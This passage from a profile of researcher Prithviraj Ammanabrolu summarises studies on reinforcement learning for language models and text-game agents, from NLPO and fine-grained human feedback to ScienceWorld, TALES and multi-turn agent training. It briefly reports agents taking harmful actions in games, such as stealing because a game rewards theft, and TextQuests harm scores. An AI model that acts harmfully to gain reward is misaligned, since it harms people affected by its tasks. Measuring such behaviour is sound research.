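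Ramamurthy and colleagues found that labeling reviews as positive or negative to train a reward for RL helped more than giving a supervised model five times as much data. On the table task, a model with 220 million parameters, trained with supervision and then NLPO, beat supervised models with 3 billion or more.

The library attracted users, but its development stopped as RL for language models spread. According to pt-edge, an automated index of software projects, its developers last changed the code on 1 March 2024, and about 2,400 people had bookmarked it on GitHub by April 2026. NLPO does not seem to have displaced PPO, though the evidence is limited. CarperAI's *trlX*, another library for the same purpose, offered PPO and an alternative other than NLPO. Ammanabrolu's next paper on the subject also used PPO.

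### Separate rewards for separate errors

That paper was about RL from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual method, people compare two or more outputs for the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any output a single score. They then train the language model by RL to write outputs that score highly. The reward model is necessary because RL needs far more judgments than people could give.

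For each pair, the reward model learns by minimizing

L = −log σ(R(preferred) − R(other))

where R is its score and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred output scores 2 and the other 1, the reward model puts the probability that people prefer the first at about 73%, and training pushes this number up. Ramamurthy and colleagues had tried this on a small scale with 417 pairs of sentences. Raters chose the resulting model's sentences 682 times, against 587 for a model trained on an automatic measure.

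If an answer has one false sentence and four true ones, a low score for the whole answer does not show which sentence is false. This is the same sparse-reward problem found in text games. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the NeurIPS conference, addressed it by having people mark the specific errors. Ammanabrolu was sixth of nine authors and by then listed his affiliations as UC San Diego and MosaicML, where he later led work on RLHF.

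Wu and colleagues trained three reward models. One looks for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text in each part of a sentence, one checks the facts in each sentence, and one judges whether the whole answer leaves anything out. In their example, the question is whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model first answers, wrongly, that it takes longer, and then explains, correctly, that the boiling point is lower there. The rewards are:

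| Part of the answer | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
| Second sentence | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.8 |
| Whole answer | | | +0.3 | +0.3 |

In the same example, an ordinary reward model gives the whole answer −0.35, so training would discourage the correct explanation along with the mistake. With separate rewards, training discourages only the false sentence.

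In a test on reducing toxic language, the researchers changed only how often the model received a reward. Scoring the text after every sentence lowered toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for a single score at the end. GPT-2 without this training scored 0.192.

For question answering, they compared all three reward models with ordinary RLHF. The share of sentences judged free of factual errors rose from 78.1% to 81.6%. But these judgments came from the same reward model that had guided the training, so the human ratings are better evidence. On 200 questions, raters found the new method's answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They rated its overall quality higher in 30.5% of cases and lower in 24.5%, a gap small enough to be chance.

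Marking errors took workers about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers, while writing a model answer took about 15. The feedback was also easier to learn from. The ordinary reward model predicted people's preferences correctly for only 57.2% of pairs, where chance is 50%, while the completeness model was right for 70.9%.

The three rewards also conflicted. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers grew from about 102 tokens to 179 because the model copied long stretches of its source material. Without the factuality reward, it gave direct answers but made things up. This trade-off lets developers adjust a model's style by changing the rewards' weights, but they have to decide which kinds of error matter for each new task.

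### ScienceWorld: practice against size

The text game ScienceWorld also gives rewards along the way. An agent might earn part of its score for turning on a stove before it has melted anything. Wang, Jansen and colleagues built the game to find out whether models that could answer school science questions could also do the experiments (*ScienceWorld*, 2022). Ammanabrolu was the last of the four authors. The best models of the time correctly answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions from school science exams. To test whether a fork conducts electricity in the game, an agent must find the fork, wire it into a circuit with a battery and a bulb, see whether the bulb lights, and put the fork in the right box.

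The game has 30 kinds of task with about 7,200 variations, and the researchers reserved some substances, plants and animals for the final test. DRRN, the small agent that outdid far larger models, had 1.5 million parameters. It trained in eight copies of the game at once and scored an average of 0.17 out of 1. Two models with 11 billion parameters, trained on science questions and then to imitate over 200,000 steps of expert play, each scored 0.08. Like DRRN, they had access to the list of valid actions. KG-A2C scored 0.11 without using the list in the test.

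Model size and exam knowledge were therefore not enough to act competently in the game, but the results do not show that practice is generally better than demonstrations. All the scores were low, and on one easy task an agent that picked valid actions at random beat every trained agent. CALM, which combined practice with suggestions from a language model, averaged 0.05. The large models also differed from DRRN in ways besides how they learned. For instance, their input included little of what they had already done, a serious handicap in an experiment with dozens of steps.

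Two later studies suggest that this handicap mattered a great deal. In *SwiftSage*, on which Ammanabrolu was seventh of nine authors, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained a 770-million-parameter model purely by having it copy expert play. It scored 49.2 out of 100, compared with 15.6 for DRRN and 14.7 for one of the 11-billion-parameter models. Lin and colleagues attributed the higher score to a record of the last ten actions and a better balance of examples. Ciosici, Hedges and colleagues (2023) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Remember what you did so you know what to do next*. Their 6-billion-parameter language model scored 1.4 times as much as the best RL agent when given only the current step, and 3.3 times as much when its input included as many earlier steps as would fit.

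Copying could therefore beat practice by a wide margin once the model could see its own history, which weakens ScienceWorld as evidence for Ammanabrolu's view that agents learn best by acting. The original comparison also treated practice and large language models as alternatives, but researchers have since combined them. In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, a 7-billion-parameter language model learned by RL inside ScienceWorld.

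## Research at UC San Diego and public statements on AI

At UC San Diego, Ammanabrolu went back to text games, this time with large language models as the players. The PEARLS Lab describes its research program in terms of what to do, why, and how. An agent should learn how to act from people's feedback, and use a model of the world to work out what to do in its present situation and why. For example, an agent asked to make tea could use a world model to work out that the kettle needs water before it goes on the stove, but it would need the person's feedback to learn that the last cup was too strong.

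The PEARLS Lab wants these world models to be "neurosymbolic", combining neural networks with explicit facts or rules. KG-A2C, which used a knowledge graph, was an early agent of this type. The lab also lists projects on storytelling, software tool use and RL agents that can explain their actions.

Two of the lab's 2025 projects are simulators. In MINDcraft, language agents control characters in the video game Minecraft and have to cooperate on shared tasks. ∞-THOR tests memory with household tasks so long that an agent may need to recall something it saw hundreds of steps earlier. Two other papers from that year are closer to Ammanabrolu's doctoral work. One measures how well language models play text games without practice, and the other is about how to train them through practice.

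### TALES: generated games and human-written ones

*TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines 122 games from five existing collections into one test. Four of the collections have computer-generated worlds or tasks. The fifth, Jericho, consists of games that people wrote for others to enjoy.

The researchers wanted to see whether a model can combine several kinds of reasoning over a long series of choices. A player has to find the way back to earlier rooms, apply general knowledge (a locked door needs a key), learn a game's quirks from failed commands, and keep track of which facts matter now. One mistake can ruin every later step. If an agent does not notice that it failed to pick up an object, for example, its later attempts to use the object will also fail.

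The researchers gave the models very little help, with only a short prompt to aim for the highest score, reply with a single short command, and try "help" when stuck. They stopped each game after 100 steps and normally ran it five times. They also wrote a simple entry test based on the children's game Simon Says, in which the model must repeat a list of commands in order. Only nine of the 34 models did well on the hardest version. Scores on this test strongly predicted progress in the other games, with a correlation of 0.83.

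The best average scores in April 2025, shown below, come from several different models. They appear next to the scores of OpenAI's o3, which the researchers tested later.

| Collection | Games | Average length of a solution, in commands | Best score, April 2025 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 10 | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 33 | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| ALFWorld | 12 | 6 | 83.3% | 88.3% |
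| ScienceWorld | 30 | 42 | 82.3% | 93.0% |
| Jericho | 54 | 87 | 13.4% | 15.7% |

The 13.4% score on Jericho comes from a single run of a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 100-step limit explains part of the gap, because even a player following a perfect walkthrough earns only 57% of Jericho's points in 100 steps, but 13.4% is less than a quarter of that. Cui and colleagues found that the models lost track of important information scattered through a long game. Jericho's games also vary far more in genre and style than the generated ones. The models scored low even though they had probably seen text about some of these games during training.

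The ScienceWorld scores bear on Ammanabrolu's older argument about practice. In 2022, a small agent that had practiced in the game scored just 17% but still beat far larger models. Three years later, o3 scored 93% without that practice. TALES includes only one version of each of the 30 tasks, but this difference between the tests cannot explain so large a gap in scores. Very large models no longer need practice in ScienceWorld to do well there. They did not necessarily learn everything from fixed text, however, since OpenAI also trained o3 with RL on other problems.

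### How newer models play

In March 2026, o3 still led the leaderboard for Microsoft's *TALE Suite*, with an overall score of 58.7%. The score counts all 122 games equally, and the 54 Jericho games lowered it considerably. On the other 68 games, o3 averaged 93%. The leaderboard included no models from 2026, so the evidence on newer models comes from other games.

In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested models on 25 games by Infocom, the publisher whose games Hendrycks and colleagues had used to study immoral behavior. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 37.8% without help and 71.2% when it could read the games' official hints. Because the hints helped so much, solving the puzzles must have been a larger obstacle than typing commands the games would accept. These percentages are not comparable with those from TALES. According to Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), which describes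 the same test, models had up to 500 steps, and the researchers measured progress by the essential puzzles and events completed, not by points.

TextQuests also gives each model a score for harmful actions. Without hints, o3 and xAI's Grok 4 got about equally far, at 30.9% and 31.2%, but o3's harm score was 18.7 and Grok 4's was 30.4. Ammanabrolu had likewise found in his experiments with GALAD that agents behaving worse did not get further.

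A test on Zork I allows a more direct comparison with his early agents. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) gave chatbots from three companies up to 500 moves per game. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 of the 350 points, well above the 41.6 of MC!Q\*BERT, which had trained on that game, and about as good as the best of the ten human beginners in Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht's study. Giving the chatbots a detailed manual made no difference. ChatGPT 5.2 kept returning to a mailbox it had already emptied. In one game, Claude dropped its lantern to mark its path through a maze and later reached a dark area without a light, a mistake similar to that of the agents that had walked into the grue's cellar six years before.

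Those chatbots are now out of date. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, describes a game with ten rooms, three keys and a room that the player rotates with a crank. The author had tested new models on it for months before an agent running on Claude Opus 5 became the first to solve it.

GPT-6 Astra's results are stronger evidence of progress, though not in a text game. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the situation. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median human tester. The PEARLS Lab proposed building explicit world models into its agents, and KG-DQN had needed handwritten rules to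 complete its map, but GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, produced something similar by itself.

The strongest models of late 2026 would therefore probably score far above 16% on Jericho. Researchers who develop methods for language agents still treat Jericho as the hardest part of their tests, as in *DORA Explorer* (2026), which uses TALES, and *SGG-ReflAct* (2026). *DORA Explorer* presents a method meant to make models explore more without further training. In its tests, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, visited many more distinct game states with this method than with ordinary prompts.

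### Training language models over many turns

In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) studied which choices matter when training language agents with RL. In multi-turn RL, a model gives a command, reads the result and gives another, and it may find out only at the end whether it succeeded, whereas in single-turn RL it writes one answer and gets one score. They tested small models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on TextWorld, ALFWorld and SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks such as fixing bugs. The models had to write their own commands without a list of valid actions, which KG-A2C had needed during training.

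A game responds only to a complete command, not to single tokens. Wang and Ammanabrolu therefore attach the reward for each turn to the token that ends the command, and every other token gets zero. With PPO, the actor-critic method that Ammanabrolu had used at the Allen Institute, the critic then passes credit back to earlier tokens. For each token it calculates

δ = r + γV′ − V

where r is the token's reward, V and V′ are the critic's estimates of future reward before and after the token, and γ makes distant rewards count for less. A token's advantage is its own δ plus those of all later tokens, with weights that shrink with distance.

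Suppose the last command of a game is "open chest", and it earns a reward of 1. The critic predicts 0.2 before the command, 0.3 after "open", 0.6 after "chest", and 0 once the game is over. If γ is 1, δ is 0.1 for "open", 0.3 for "chest" and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for the end token. Without the shrinking weights, the advantages are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, so training makes all three tokens more likely. The sum also runs across turns, so an earlier command that earned no reward, such as "take lamp", can get credit for making the later reward possible.

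**Environment.** The smallest TextWorld games had two rooms and three objects, and the largest had eight rooms and twelve objects. All required four correct commands. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had these success rates:

| Rooms | Objects | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 17% | 88% |
| 8 | 3 | 7% | 68% |
| 2 | 12 | 8% | 54% |
| 8 | 12 | 3% | 51% |

Extra objects were harder to deal with than extra rooms. Some of the skill carried over, since a model that practiced only with eight rooms and three objects also reached 51% in the largest games. But when the researchers first trained a model to copy solutions from ALFWorld and then gave it RL in TextWorld, its performance collapsed. The reverse order failed too. Both games are text worlds full of rooms and household objects, so practice in one game may not help even in a similar one.

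**Policy.** The researchers also compared training through practice with training on demonstrations of correct solutions. They assumed that one demonstration takes as many resources as ten practice games, and gave each mixture of the two the same budget. The table includes a model that only practiced and had a larger budget. All the models trained on the smallest games. The harder test games had four rooms, six objects and solutions eight commands long.

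| Training | Smallest games | Harder games |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 practice games | 88% | 12% |
| 60 demonstrations, then 400 practice games | 85% | 59% |
| 100 demonstrations | 95% | 55% |

Wang and Ammanabrolu recommend mixing copying with practice and conclude that RL is essential for generalization. But copying alone carried over to harder games far better than practice alone, and was only four percentage points behind the mixture. With 40 demonstrations, adding practice lowered success on the harder games from 51% to 44%. The results support combining the two methods, as Ammanabrolu had done since KG-DQN, but they do not show that practice is responsible for the generalization.

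The choice of RL algorithm also mattered, and PPO did best in TextWorld. GRPO, a popular alternative that has no critic and instead compares several attempts at the same task, barely improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The paper's closing advice is that PPO and GRPO are better than a third algorithm, RLOO, but GRPO did worse than RLOO in the paper's TextWorld results.

Denser rewards help only if they guide the agent toward completing the task. In TextWorld, PPO succeeded in 41% of games when the reward came only at the end and 58% when it came at almost every step. With a reward about every three steps, it succeeded in 29%, no better than before training.

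On SWE-Gym, the 8-billion-parameter model started at 4%. It reached 4.2% when the reward was only for code that passed every test, and 22% when the reward was the share of tests passed. Tests written by other language models were poor substitutes for real ones, with results of 7.2% and 9.3%. Partial credit eases the problem of sparse rewards, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because the evaluation used just 25 tasks and the paper calls its measure a success rate in some places and the share of tests passed in another. If it is the share of tests passed, partial credit trained the model on the same quantity that the evaluation measured.

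### What practice improves

Later work supports the basic finding that multi-turn RL helps with programming tasks. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes software for this kind of training. It used 293 SWE-Gym tasks to train models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which improved on a separate set of programming problems, SWE-Bench Verified.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined where such gains come from. They put models from before and after RL into identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose better in only 46.8% of situations in a programming test and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the choice, the trained model did better in about two thirds of cases on both tests. Starting from such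 mistakes, it finished 51.3% of FrozenLake games, compared with 38.6% for the model from before RL.

RL had therefore mainly taught the models to recover from errors and to keep going through long tasks. These skills need time to help, and when Zhu and colleagues reduced the number of turns, the trained models' advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. Wang and Ammanabrolu's coding results were similar. Their model gained nothing from RL when limited to 10 tool uses per task, but its score rose to 22% with 40. An agent that succeeds by correcting its mistakes is also a poor choice for tasks where a mistake, such as deleting a database, can't be undone.

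### Public statements

Ammanabrolu has said publicly that RL can teach models new things. Other researchers have argued that it mostly makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already give. The evidence comes from earlier research on single-turn tasks, described by Zhu and colleagues, which found that RL did not enable a model to solve problems that the original model could not solve with enough attempts.

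Their own multi-turn experiments favor Ammanabrolu's position. The trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, even though the untrained models rated most of the individual actions as plausible. Small improvements in reliability compound over a long task. A model with an 80% chance of choosing correctly at each of 20 steps will get through all of them about 1% of the time, while a model with a 95% chance will do so about 36% of the time. Whether this is a new ability or a more reliable use of old ones is partly a matter of definition, and the untrained models might still catch up with many more attempts.

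His other comments on AI are brief. He considers safety debates unproductive when they assume a "Machine God in a box", presumably a single all-powerful system that people must keep confined. His own safety research has dealt with more ordinary problems, such as agents that steal because a game rewards theft. He has also said he fears that most people may become economically obsolete if there is no plan for the transition, so he does not seem to think AI's risks are small. In 2025 he gave a talk at IVADO, an AI research consortium in Montreal, on balancing safety and capability.
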